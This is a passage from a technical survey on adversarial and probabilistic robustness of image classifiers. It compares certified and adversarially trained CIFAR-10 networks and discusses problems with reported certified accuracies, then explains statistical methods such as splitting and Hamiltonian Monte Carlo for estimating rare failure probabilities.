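|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | Student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | Student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

At 8/255, the teacher withstood AutoAttack on more images than the student did, but the verifier could not prove the teacher robust on any of them. The student's certified accuracy has an error of about four percentage points because the sample contained only 500 images. On the full test set, attacked accuracy averaged 36.40% and certified accuracy 35.05% over six training runs.

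Some adversarially trained networks can still be partly verified. On TinyImageNet, at the smaller radius of 1/255, De Palma's verifier proved an adversarially trained teacher network robust on 17.4% of the first 500 images. The teacher's attacked accuracy was 34.17%.

Melis and colleagues use the teacher differently in AD-CERT. They train the student to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the unchanged image, and add the usual interval loss. Standard adversarial training can always lower its loss by widening the margin, but in AD-CERT the teacher sets a finite target. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 90% and "dog" 5%, the student's target margin between the two is log(90/5), or about 2.9. AD-CERT certified 65.08% of images at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255, slightly more than the 64.60% and 35.52% of De Palma's student on the full test set.

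Melis and colleagues also retrained De Palma's method with their own teacher and settings, and it certified only 59.80% at 2/255, almost five points less than De Palma had reported. They acknowledge that more tuning might reduce the difference. The choice of teacher and settings can therefore change certified accuracy by more than the half-point by which one method beats another.

### Networks built for the ℓ∞ norm

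At 8/255, SortNet, a 2022 network with a different architecture, does better than all of these, with a certified accuracy of 40.39% and a clean accuracy of 54.84%. Each of its neurons shifts its inputs, sorts their absolute values and takes a weighted sum, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. If no input changes by more than ε, the neuron's output cannot change by more than ε, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the ℓ∞ norm.

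*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for the certificates of such networks. For the ℓ∞ norm, the certified radius is half the margin, because a perturbation of size ε may lower the correct class's score by ε and raise another class's score by ε. An image is therefore certifiably robust at 8/255 if its margin exceeds 16/255, or about 0.063.

SortNet's advantage disappears at smaller radii. At 2/255 it certifies 56.94%, eight points less than AD-CERT, and on TinyImageNet at 1/255 it certifies 18.18% against 28.19%. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at the larger radius. The approximation theorems of Baader and colleagues show that suitable ReLU networks exist for any finite set of images with a robust classifier, so any such limitation would have to come from training or network size.

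In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) added up to ten million images to SortNet's training data, generated by a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. They also removed dropout, a common method that reduces overfitting by switching off random parts of the network during training. With both changes, certified accuracy at 8/255 rose to 41.78%, with a clean accuracy of 54.75%. Without generated images, removing dropout had lowered certified accuracy from 39.72% to 37.44%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, generated images raised SortNet's certified accuracy from 9.20% to 17.28%. The highest attacked accuracy for CIFAR-100 on RobustBench is 42.66%.

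### The largest networks under attack

The CIFAR-10 network with 73.71% attacked accuracy is a WideResNet-94-16, with 94 layers and about 366 million parameters. Its developers used adversarial training with 300 million generated images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set. Its clean accuracy is 93.68%.

Network size strongly affects accuracy under attack in adversarial training. RobustBench lists three networks from the same 2021 project, each trained with 100 million generated images. The 18-layer network reaches 58.50% under attack, the 28-layer network 63.38%, and the 70-layer network 66.10%. Better generated images also help. A 28-layer network from 2023 reaches 67.31% with only 20 million images from a newer diffusion model, although its training differed in other ways too. The original network of Mądry and colleagues, trained without additional data, reaches 44.04%.

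Certified training has not yet had the same benefit. Altstidl and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single graphics card and lacked the compute to enlarge SortNet, which consists largely of fully connected layers whose computation grows with the square of their width. The billion-parameter Lipschitz networks of Hu and colleagues are for the ℓ2 norm, and doubling their size on ImageNet added only about one percentage point of certified accuracy.

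### Dividing the gap

The table uses De Palma's two networks to divide the gap between the top attacked accuracy and the student's certified accuracy on the full test set into parts, given in percentage points. RobustBench does not rank CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, so one entry is missing.

| Comparison | What differs | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top RobustBench network and teacher, both under attack | Size, data and training recipe | – | 32.1 |
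| Teacher and student, both under attack | Training for verification | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Student under attack and student certified | Failed proofs or missed errors | 6.1 | 1.3 |

At 8/255 the parts add up to 38.2 points, and using SortNet with generated images instead of the student recovers 6.3 of them. By far the largest part, 32.1 points, is the difference between two adversarially trained networks, which has nothing to do with verification. How much of that difference comes from size and how much from data has not been measured, but the three networks from 2021 suggest that size alone is worth several points. Nobody knows whether certified networks would gain as much from the same size and data. SortNet gained only 1.4 points from ten million images, which suggests they might not.

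The second part, the accuracy given up to make proofs succeed, was also measured by comparing networks with the same architecture. The measured difference may overstate the loss, because AutoAttack may have missed more errors in the teacher than in the student.

The student's gap consists of images that AutoAttack could not break and the verifier could not prove robust. Other networks trained for verification have a similarly small gap at 8/255. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists 35.4% attacked accuracy and 35.3% certified accuracy for a network trained on intervals alone. At 2/255, it lists 65.9% and 62.7% for STAPS, a method related to SABR. The gap is larger at 2/255 because the best methods there put less weight on interval bounds, which makes their networks harder to verify.

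The table omits the teacher's certified accuracy, which is 41.6 points below its attacked accuracy at 8/255 and 72.1 points below at 2/255, the widest gaps for that architecture. For each image in the gap, either the attack missed an adversarial example or the verifier failed to prove that none exists, and no experiment has separated the two cases.

There are two reasons to think that most of these are failed proofs. On networks where verifiers succeed, attacks miss at most about one image in 100 at 8/255. Later attacks have also hardly changed the results of ordinary adversarially trained networks. For the two projects that dominated the RobustBench ranking in 2021, stronger attacks lowered accuracy by no more than 0.13 points. Neither reason is conclusive, because networks that are easy to verify may also be easy to attack, and many entries may not have faced a determined attack.

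Attacks have missed much more when developers added other components to an adversarially trained network. RobustBench records these cases by listing the best known robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack result. One network's accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% after researchers also tried adversarial images made for the network it was based on. MeanSparse, which removes small variations in a trained network's internal values, scored 75.28% when added to the top network. An attack that used a smoother approximation of MeanSparse to compute gradients reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the same network's accuracy without MeanSparse.

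### The cost in clean accuracy

Both kinds of training also make a network less accurate on unchanged images, but certified training lowers this clean accuracy far more. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The robust networks' clean accuracy was on average 12.0 points below that of the best ordinary network, which scores 99.50%. For the ten most robust networks the gap was only 5.9 points, so the networks that best resist attacks did not lose the most clean accuracy. Part of the average gap comes from older architectures. Robust networks were 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, although more than half of them had to be compared with a similar one.

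SortNet with generated images is 44.8 points below the same best ordinary network, and De Palma's student at 8/255 is 44.4 points below it. About half of the student's gap comes from the teacher, which has a small architecture and adversarial training and already scores 21.3 points below the best ordinary network. Training for verification lowers accuracy by another 23.0 points, almost five times what the student loses under attack. Interval training therefore mainly loses images that the teacher classified correctly but not robustly.

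The loss in clean accuracy is smaller at 2/255. The student's clean accuracy is 6.7 points below its teacher's, and AD-CERT's is 9.5 points below its own teacher's. A developer who needs proofs can keep around 80% clean accuracy at this radius, but only about 55% at 8/255.

### Problems with reported certified accuracies

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the usual way of comparing certified training methods is misleading. Each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, but papers normally report only one setting per method. One method may look better only because its developers chose a different balance or tuned it more carefully.

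Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for the whole range of good trade-offs between the two kinds of accuracy. For each method and radius, they automatically searched 300 configurations, varying the learning rate, the training radius, the weight on the interval loss and other settings. They kept each configuration that no other beat on one kind of accuracy without doing worse on the other, then ran a complete verifier on a selection of the resulting networks.

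The search improved nearly all published results, and older methods often gained the most. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020 that combines linear and interval bounds, gained almost 6 points of clean accuracy over the best earlier results. SABR gained more than one point in both clean and certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP gained about two points in both.

At 8/255, they found that progress had stalled. Every method they compared, including plain interval training from 2018, was the best choice for some balance of clean and certified accuracy. Figures collected by Melis and colleagues support this. Six methods for ReLU networks, including their own, certify between 35.25% and 35.84% of images, a difference of 59 images in 10,000. De Palma's average over six runs of a single method has a margin of error of half a percentage point, so most of this ranking could be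 due to chance.

More seriously, researchers commonly choose their settings on the same test images that they use to report accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable, then repeated the search with a fifth of the training images held out for choosing settings. The trade-offs on the test set were worse in every case. Each certificate for a test image is still a valid proof, but the share of new images that a verifier could certify is probably lower than the published percentages.

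They also found that long verification runs add little. Reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the CIFAR-10 trade-offs unchanged, while the total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours. Most images that are undecided after 100 seconds therefore stay undecided even with ten times as long. Kaulen and colleagues want researchers to aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of using ever longer time limits.

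### Auditing with planted examples

Attacked accuracy is an average over ordinary test images, so it may hide places where a network is unusually fragile. In November 2026, Jung and Szyller proposed an audit that creates such places deliberately. It uses canaries, training images with false labels, and works as follows:

1. Train a reference network and estimate the lowest margin an attack could reach around each training image. The estimate is the current margin minus ε times the sum of the absolute slopes.
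2. Choose the images with the lowest estimates and change each label to the wrong class that scores highest.
3. Train the defended network on the altered training set.
4. For each canary that the network has learned to give the false label, search within the radius for a change that restores the true label.

Jung and Szyller planted 500 canaries, images with false labels, among the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues learned 67.4% of the false labels. PGD restored the true label for 91.1% of those images within 8/255, and for 61.1% within 4/255. A standard attack on correctly classified test images succeeded on only 36.8%. The audit also distinguished this defence from TRADES, a variant that balances clean accuracy against robustness. TRADES had almost the same attacked accuracy, but PGD restored the true label for only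 64.3% of its canaries.

The high success rate is weaker evidence of a hidden flaw than it appears. A canary usually looks like the correctly labelled images around it, so the network has to learn an exception, and the attack only has to push the image back to the answer that the rest of the data supports. An attacker normally has to push an image away from that answer. The result does show that adversarial training can fail even on the images and labels used in training, but it does not change the estimate of robustness on ordinary photographs.

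Jung and Szyller also audited certificates and found no errors inside a certified radius for either randomized smoothing or CROWN-IBP. The certified radii were much smaller around the canaries than around ordinary images. For CROWN-IBP, they averaged 2.3/255 around canaries and 11.7/255 around ordinary images. About 4.6% of the canaries had a radius of zero, so the certifier gave no robustness guarantee for them.

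## What does probabilistic robustness measure?

Probabilistic robustness measures how common errors are in an image's perturbation region. An image fails the worst-case requirement if the region contains any error, whether errors fill half of it or a billionth. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) contrasts probabilistic robustness with three worst-case questions: whether the region contains an error, how large the region can be before it contains one, and which perturbation produces the highest loss.

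### The failure probability of one input

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, gave the first formal definition. It needs a trained network, a property that the network should have, and a distribution of inputs. For a classifier, the property is a positive margin, and the distribution is the perturbation distribution around the original input. The measure is

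failure probability = ∫ 1[margin(x′) ≤ 0] p(x′) dx′,

where p is the density of the distribution, and the bracket equals 1 if the margin at the changed input x′ is zero or negative and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the probability of all the changes that cause an error. For the two-input classifier with margin 10 × (1.8 − a − b), whose errors fill a small triangle in one corner of a square, the failure probability is 0.005. Probabilistic robustness is 1 minus this number, or 99.5%.

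Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. Training is unlikely to make such a network perfectly robust, and the network may be too large to verify even if it were. The manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe to sell. A single counterexample from a verifier helps little with that decision, but the manufacturer can compare a failure probability with an acceptable level of risk.

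### Two measures for a test set

Researchers commonly summarise the failure probabilities of many inputs in two ways. One is to average them, which gives the chance that a random change to a random test input causes an error. Zhao traces this average to *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019). The other is to choose a tolerance ρ and compute the share of inputs whose failure probability is at most ρ.

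The average failure probability and the share of inputs that are robust at a given tolerance can rank networks differently. Suppose network A fails on 2% of the random changes to every image, while network B never fails on 96% of the images and fails on half of the changes to the rest. Both have an average failure probability of 2%, but at a tolerance of 1%, network A is robust on no images and network B on 96% of them. The average still limits the share of inputs with a failure probability above ρ, which is at most the average divided by ρ. With an average of 2%, at most a fifth of the inputs can fail on more than 10% of changes.

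Researchers also disagree about which inputs to count. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues compute both measures only over images the network classifies correctly when unchanged, because a network that reliably repeats a wrong answer is not robust in any useful sense. Attacked accuracy is a share of all test images, so the *PRBench* share must be multiplied by clean accuracy before the two can be compared. For example, a network with 80% clean accuracy that meets the tolerance on 95% of the images it classifies correctly is probabilistically robust on 76% of the test set.

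### From the average to the worst case

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, place random and worst-case robustness on one scale. They raise the loss of each random change to a power q, take the average, and undo the power:

(average of loss^q)^(1/q).

At q = 1, this is the ordinary average loss. A larger q gives more weight to the changes with the highest loss, and as q grows without limit, the result approaches the maximum loss in the region. For the two-input classifier, the result rises from 0.012 at q = 1 to 0.86 at q = 10 and 1.86 at q = 100, compared with a maximum loss of 2.13.

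The table shows Rice and colleagues' results for three CIFAR-10 networks, with random perturbations drawn uniformly from an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.03, just under 8/255. The last column gives the loss under PGD.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| With random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
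| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The adversarially trained network has the highest loss of the three at q = 1 and the lowest from q = 100 onwards, so which network is most robust depends on the value of q a developer chooses.

Robey and colleagues object that nobody knows how to choose q, since no value corresponds to a clear robustness property, and that the formula is too hard to compute during training. A tolerance is easier to interpret. At a tolerance of 1%, a developer ignores the worst 1% of changes and looks at the worst that remains. The two-input classifier passes because its remaining margins are all above 0.83. This test doesn't measure how bad the excluded changes are, but conditional value-at-risk does, by averaging over them. The classifier's average margin over the worst 1% is −0.11, so it would fail a test that required this average to be positive.

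### How far the two notions differ in high dimensions

A classifier with thousands of inputs can almost never fail under random changes and still have errors very close by, whereas in two dimensions such a low failure rate leaves little room for errors. For the earlier linear classifier with 3,072 inputs of equal weight w, the worst change lowers the margin by 3,072wε, which is 96 times the standard deviation of 32wε under uniform random changes. For d inputs, the worst change lowers the margin by dwε and the standard deviation is wε√(d/3), so the ratio is √(3d), which grows with the size of the image.

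Suppose the margin at some image is five standard deviations, or 160wε. A random change then causes an error about 3 times in 10 million, but an attacker can cause one by changing each value by about 5% of the radius. At a radius of 8/255, that is less than half a colour step per value. Image files allow only whole steps, but the attacker can achieve the same effect by changing about 1,280 of the 3,072 values by one step each. The table gives the same comparison for other margins.

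| Margin, in standard deviations | Random changes that cause an error | Share of the radius an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1 in 100 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 3 in 10 million | 5.2% |
| 48 | fewer than 1 in 10^500 | 50% |
| 96 | none | 100% |

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) measures adversarial robustness as a distance, the average ℓ2 size of the smallest change that flips the classifier's answer. At the image with a margin of five standard deviations, the smallest such change has length 2.9ε. Random changes nearly always have a length close to 32ε, about eleven times as long, but they almost never flip the answer because almost none of that length is in the harmful direction.

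The gap is just as visible in neural networks, which are not linear. In *PRBench*, an undefended CIFAR-10 network gave the right answer for 97.64% of random changes, but its accuracy under attack was 0.0%.

### Why sampling cannot rule out an error

Webb and colleagues treat a failure probability of exactly zero as equivalent to a proof of worst-case robustness, but they warn that counterexamples could lie on a set that has probability zero. For a continuous network, this can happen only with ties, where the margin is exactly zero. If the margin is negative at some point, it is also negative in a small neighbourhood of that point, which has positive probability under any distribution that reaches every part of the region. Ties can occur on a set without volume, such as the line a = b for the margin |a − b|.

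In principle, then, the failure probability determines whether a clear error exists, but sampling cannot measure it precisely enough to tell. Suppose the errors fill an ℓ∞ ball a tenth as wide as the region. In each dimension, a random change has one chance in ten of landing in the right range, so for a CIFAR-10 image the ball fills 10^−3072 of the region. A computer that had tested a trillion random changes every second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10^29 and would almost certainly have found no error.

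A Lipschitz constant L for the margin does little to help a probabilistic guarantee rule out errors. If the margin at some point is −m, every point closer than m/L is also an error, so the pocket of errors around it has a minimum size. A proof that the failure probability is below the volume of the smallest possible pocket would rule out a margin of −m. For images, this volume usually has thousands of zeros after the decimal point, far below what ordinary sampling can establish.

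The same calculation shows why even q = 1,000 can be far from the worst case. If a pocket fills a share V of the region and has a loss of at least M, the result on Rice and colleagues' scale is at least M × V^(1/q). For V = 10^−3072, this lower bound is less than a thousandth of M at q = 1,000 and reaches about half of M only at q = 10,000. The ordinary network in their table had a loss of 4.991 at q = 1,000 and 18.142 under PGD.

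### How a tolerance raises the limit on accuracy

Probabilistic robustness is a weaker requirement than worst-case robustness, so a classifier may be able to achieve it with a smaller loss of accuracy. Zhang and Sun had derived a limit on worst-case accuracy from uncertain labels, and they then asked how allowing a tolerance ρ changes that limit. They count an input as a success if the classifier labels it correctly and at most a fraction ρ of random changes to the input alter its answer. Probabilistic robust accuracy is the fraction of all inputs that are successes.

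Their analysis makes three assumptions:

- The tolerance is below one half, so that at most one class can dominate the region around an input.
- The perturbation distribution has the same shape around every input.
- Its density is symmetric and never rises with distance from the centre. Uniform and Gaussian noise both qualify.

#### Voting over the region

Zhang and Sun conclude that the best possible classifier gives each input the answer that is most common in the region around it. Any other answer would differ from those in at least half of the region and so exceed the tolerance. Randomized smoothing also uses the most common answer around an input to certify a radius.

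In their experiments, a vote over 100 random changes raised probabilistic robust accuracy for all twelve combinations of four datasets and three training methods. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 2/255 and a tolerance of 10%, a network trained with data augmentation improved from 76.07% to 81.38%. A network trained with the method of Robey and colleagues, which already aims at probabilistic robustness, improved only from 90.63% to 90.77%.

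The proof does not show that voting always helps. It compares two answers at one input while keeping the answers around that input fixed, but voting everywhere changes those answers too. Near the edge of a small, round area of one class, more than half of the perturbation region around each input lies outside the area, so voting shrinks the area. An input at its centre may then no longer meet the tolerance.

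#### A smaller region with no errors

Zhang and Sun also link the two kinds of robustness directly. Suppose a classifier is probabilistically robust at a cat image and at a dog image. At most a share ρ of the cat image's region can have an answer other than "cat", and at most a share ρ of the dog image's region an answer other than "dog". Every point that lies in both regions breaks one of these rules, so the overlap can fill at most 2ρ of either region. For uniform noise in an ℓ∞ ball with n input values, the two images must then be at least 2ε(1 − (2ρ)^(1/n)) apart. A classifier that copies the answer of the nearest such image is therefore free of errors within half that distance of each of them:

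smaller radius = ε × (1 − (2ρ)^(1/n)).

Probabilistic robust accuracy at radius ε therefore cannot exceed the best possible worst-case accuracy at the smaller radius. Zhang and Sun also claim that the optimal classifier is itself worst-case robust within the smaller radius. This claim needs an extra condition, because a classifier could misclassify a tiny region beside a robust input without lowering its accuracy if no data ever fell in that region. The limit on accuracy holds with or without the condition.

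The smaller radius depends heavily on the number of input values. At a tolerance of 10%, it is 55% of ε for two values but only 0.05% of ε for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. If ε is 2/255, this last radius is about a thousandth of a colour step. No other image file is that close to the original, so the worst-case guarantee covers no other file. For the smaller radius to be half of ε on a CIFAR-10 image, the tolerance would have to be about 10^−925.

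#### The measured limits

The limit on probabilistic robust accuracy rises with the tolerance, since a classifier that meets a strict tolerance also meets a looser one. It always lies between the limits on worst-case and clean accuracy. Zhang and Sun estimated all three limits for four datasets at a tolerance of 10%. On the image datasets, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, the probabilistic limit was close to the clean limit and more than 27% above the worst-case limit, as expected when the smaller radius is tiny. On Chan, an artificial dataset with two input values, it was close to the worst-case limit and more than 20% below the clean limit. On Moons, another two-input dataset, the three limits differed by at most 7%.

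The CIFAR-10 estimate appears to be too low. The network trained with Robey and colleagues' method came within 0.2% of it, so the estimated limit is about 91%. But *PRBench* includes a CIFAR-10 network, trained with uniform random noise, that classified 94.17% of test images correctly and met the 10% tolerance on 97.78% of those, or 92.1% of all test images. That result is for a radius of 8/255, where the true limit should be no higher than at 2/255. The conclusion that a tolerance reduces accuracy on images only slightly does not depend on the exact limit.

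### How the choice of distribution changes the answer

A failure probability describes a network together with a perturbation distribution, and two distributions on the same region can give very different results. For the linear classifier with a margin of 160wε, consider three ways to draw a change that moves no value by more than ε:

- If each value moves independently by a uniform random amount, the failure probability is about 3 in 10 million.
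- If each value moves independently by exactly ε, up or down with equal chance, the standard deviation rises from 32wε to 55wε, and the failure probability is about 1 in 500.
- If all values move together by one uniform random amount, as when a whole picture becomes brighter or darker, the failure probability is 47%.

Each value taken alone has the same distribution in the last case as in the first, and the only difference is that the changes no longer cancel. A developer who tests with independent noise on each pixel may therefore learn little about robustness to a change in lighting.

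The type of noise also matters for trained networks. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues tested an undefended CIFAR-10 network with uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise, all kept within the same radius. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian. At a radius of 8/255, the network's average probability of staying correct was between 96.0% and 97.6% for all three types. At a radius of 0.08, it was 76.2% for uniform noise, 61.9% for Gaussian noise and 61.0% for Laplace noise.

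Real disturbances can also depend on the image. For example, camera noise is stronger in dark areas, and motion blur depends on an object's speed (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*). Because the true distribution of disturbances is rarely known, Wang, Zhang and colleagues define a more cautious measure, which is the lowest probability of a correct answer under any distribution in a chosen set.

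They prove that this measure is never higher than ordinary probabilistic robustness for any single distribution in the set, and never lower than worst-case robustness. If the set contains every distribution on the region, the measure equals worst-case robustness, because one of those distributions puts all its probability on the most harmful change. This is the distribution produced by an attacker who finds that change and uses it every time.

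## How can a small failure probability be estimated or bounded?

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to draw random changes from the perturbation distribution, run the network on each changed input and count the errors. This works well when errors are common, but if they are rare, even millions of draws may contain none. A tester then needs a method that steers its samples towards errors, or a proof that covers all the changes at once.

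### Plain sampling

If the failure probability is p, the chance of seeing no error in n independent draws is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To show that fewer than one change in a million causes an error, a tester therefore needs about three million evaluations per image without an error. Testing all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images this way would take about 30 billion evaluations.

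Any errors among the draws raise the bound. The exact bound, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the value of p that solves

P(at most k errors in n draws) = 0.05,

where k is the number of errors the tester saw. For large n, the bound is about 4.7/n after one error, 6.3/n after two and 17/n after ten. A single error in three million draws thus raises the bound from 1 in a million to 1.6 in a million.

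Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra draws. With no errors in n draws, the upper bound on the failure probability is 6.9/n at 99.9% confidence. If the bounds for all 10,000 test images have to hold at the same time with 95% confidence, each is 12.2/n, so reaching a given bound takes only about four times as many draws per image as it would for a single image at 95% confidence. Estimating a small probability precisely takes many more draws. The relative error of an estimate is about 1/√(np), where p is the failure probability, so measuring a probability of one in a million to within 10% takes 100 million draws.

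The exact bound is preferable to a common approximation, the Agresti–Coull interval, because its error level holds for every n and p. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, also recommend the exact calculation, but because they say the approximation can overstate the evidence when draws are few. Their example, with two errors in 30 draws and a tolerance of 1%, does not show this. The exact test finds no evidence that the failure probability is below 1%, and the approximate interval starts at 1.53%, which suggests that the network exceeds the tolerance, so the two methods agree. With no errors in 1,000 draws, the approximation is more cautious, giving an upper bound of 0.33% compared with 0.30% for the exact calculation.

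### Stopping early

A tester who only wants to know whether the failure probability is below a tolerance can often stop early. Suppose the tolerance is 1% and the tester checks the results after 500, 5,000 and 50,000 draws. Any of the three checks could lead to a wrong conclusion, so to keep the total chance of error within 5%, the tester allows each check a third of that.

If the first 500 draws contain no errors, the upper bound is 0.8% and the network passes. If they contain 15 errors, the network fails, because a failure probability of 1% would produce that many only about twice in 10,000 tests. Only networks close to the tolerance need the longer runs, and for a network with a failure probability of 0.9%, even 50,000 draws may not be enough to decide whether it passes.

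Baluta and colleagues applied this kind of sequential testing to neural networks in 2021. Zhao describes their method as plain sampling combined with Chernoff bounds, which are simpler but looser than the exact binomial bound. Stopping early saves the most samples when a network is clearly bad. Passing a network still requires a number of samples proportional to 1/tolerance, so a tolerance of 10^−12 remains impractical.

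### Multi-level splitting

Multi-level splitting reaches such small probabilities by breaking a rare event into a chain of common ones. Physicists developed it around 1950 to simulate particles passing through a barrier, and Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. Their version works as follows:

1. Draw N random changes, for example 10,000, and calculate the margin for each.
2. Set a level so that a tenth of the samples have margins at or below it.
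3. Discard the other samples and copy the survivors until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the region or raises the margin above the level. This spreads the copies over the part of the region below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, where errors begin.
6. Multiply the shares that survived at each level.

For the linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights and an image whose margin is 7.03 standard deviations, a random change causes an error about once in 10^12 draws. A tenth of the first samples have margins below 5.75 standard deviations. Among changes below that level, a tenth have margins below 4.71, and a tenth of those are below 3.94. The sixth level is 2.28, the eleventh is 0.33 and the twelfth is zero. Each step has a probability of 0.1, so the twelve steps give an estimate of 0.1^12, or 10^−12.

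With 10,000 samples and 1,000 moves per copy, this takes about 110 million evaluations, while plain sampling would need three trillion just to establish an upper bound of 10^−12. If the samples were independent, the estimate would have a relative error of about 10%.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. A complete verifier had already decided 500 properties of this network, of which 172 had counterexamples. Splitting found a counterexample for all 172, usually in about three seconds. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws took about three minutes per property and missed the eight rarest. On a CIFAR-100 network with two million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and agreed with plain sampling wherever errors were common enough to compare.

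If a region contains no errors, the level never reaches zero, so the procedure would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it once the running estimate falls below a chosen cut-off, about 10^−109 in one experiment, and report a probability of zero. A reported zero does not prove robustness, though any error the procedure finds is a counterexample.

### A confidence bound from two samples

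*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns splitting into a test with a stated error level. At each step, the test discards only the sample with the highest margin and replaces it with a moved copy of another sample. Each replacement shrinks the part of the region still under consideration by a random factor. If the copies are independent, this factor has the same distribution for every network.

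With two samples, each replacement typically shrinks the remaining part to about 61% of its size, so reaching 10^−10 takes about 46 replacements. Some runs shrink it more slowly, so Tit and colleagues add extra replacements as a safety margin. If 64 replacements produce no error, the failure probability is below 10^−10 with 99% confidence. At 40 moves per replacement, this takes about 2,600 evaluations, while plain sampling needs 46 billion for the same confidence.

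The confidence level is exact only if each moved copy is independent of the sample it came from, which would take infinitely many moves. An experiment by Tit and colleagues on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks suggests that the remaining dependence matters. They tested 225 combinations of network and property at a threshold of 10^−50 and compared the results with a complete verifier's. Their test passed all 107 properties that the verifier had proved, but also 9 of the 112 that it had rejected. Ten repeated runs gave the same results.

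They attribute the nine wrong results to a threshold that was not low enough. But these networks have only five inputs, so a box that filled 10^−50 of the region would be one ten-billionth as wide as the region along each input. More likely, the errors filled a larger share and the samples never reached them, in which case the true error level was higher than the stated one.

The test gives a reliable upper bound on the share of robust images, because a robust image always passes. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, 85% of images passed at a threshold of 10^−35 and an incomplete verifier proved 22% robust, so the true share lies between these figures. The method also runs on large networks. For ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier, it took about 34 seconds and 1,537 evaluations per image at a radius of 0.02 and a threshold of 10^−15.

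### Following the slope of the margin

Random steps rarely lead towards errors when an input has thousands of values. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, use the gradient of the margin to guide the steps, as PGD does. Only moving downhill would find errors without measuring how common they are, so the paper uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method moves each sample like a ball that gets a random push and then rolls across a landscape that is lower where the margin is lower. An acceptance rule corrects for approximations in the calculated path so the samples keep the intended distribution.

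Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs a smooth distribution to sample from, so it can't use a hard threshold. Tit and colleagues instead give each sample a weight of e^(−β × margin) if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. They start at β = 0, where all samples count equally, and raise β in stages until only errors count. At each stage they average the ratio of new to old weight across the samples, and they multiply these averages to estimate the failure probability.

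On a linear test model, gradients made little difference at a failure probability of 10^−6 but clearly helped at 10^−12. On an MNIST network at a radius of 0.15, the method of Webb and colleagues needed at least 500 moves per level to reach the reference value, while the gradient method needed ten. On ResNet18, an ImageNet network, Webb's method estimated a failure probability of zero even with many samples and moves, although the gradient methods found errors. These results give reason to doubt low failure probabilities from short runs without gradients, including the 2021 results for the larger ResNet50, which used only 20 moves per replacement.

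The 2023 method estimates the failure probability but has no confidence bound like the 2021 test's. Its estimates are correct on average, but a typical run may still be too low. For example, the average would be exactly right if 99 out of 100 runs missed the errors and returned zero while the other returned 100 times the true value.

### When estimators miss errors

Plain sampling with n samples misses an error region whose probability is well below 1/n, but the confidence bound allows for this. The other estimators can also miss regions whose probability is far higher than their estimates.

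Splitting assumes that moving towards lower margins leads to errors. If the margin rises steeply around a small region of errors, nearly all perturbations near that region have high margins, and the procedure discards them at the first levels. The remaining samples may then gather in a wide region where the margin is low but never negative. The two-sample version is especially vulnerable because both samples descend from the same starting point after the first replacement. Gradients help samples reach a local minimum of the margin faster, but that minimum may not be an error. They may also move samples in the wrong direction on networks with gradient masking, where gradients do not point towards the nearest errors.

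Importance sampling has a similar weakness. It draws most of its samples near known errors and weights each sample to correct for this oversampling. For Gaussian noise, the best point to centre the samples on is the error closest to the original image, because it is the most probable. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) describes a search that finds this point with mixed integer programming, excludes the half-space beyond it and looks for the next. Even for an MNIST network with two layers of 20 neurons, the number of such points was huge. If a tester stops the search early, the samples will rarely fall near the remaining errors, so the estimate will usually leave them out.

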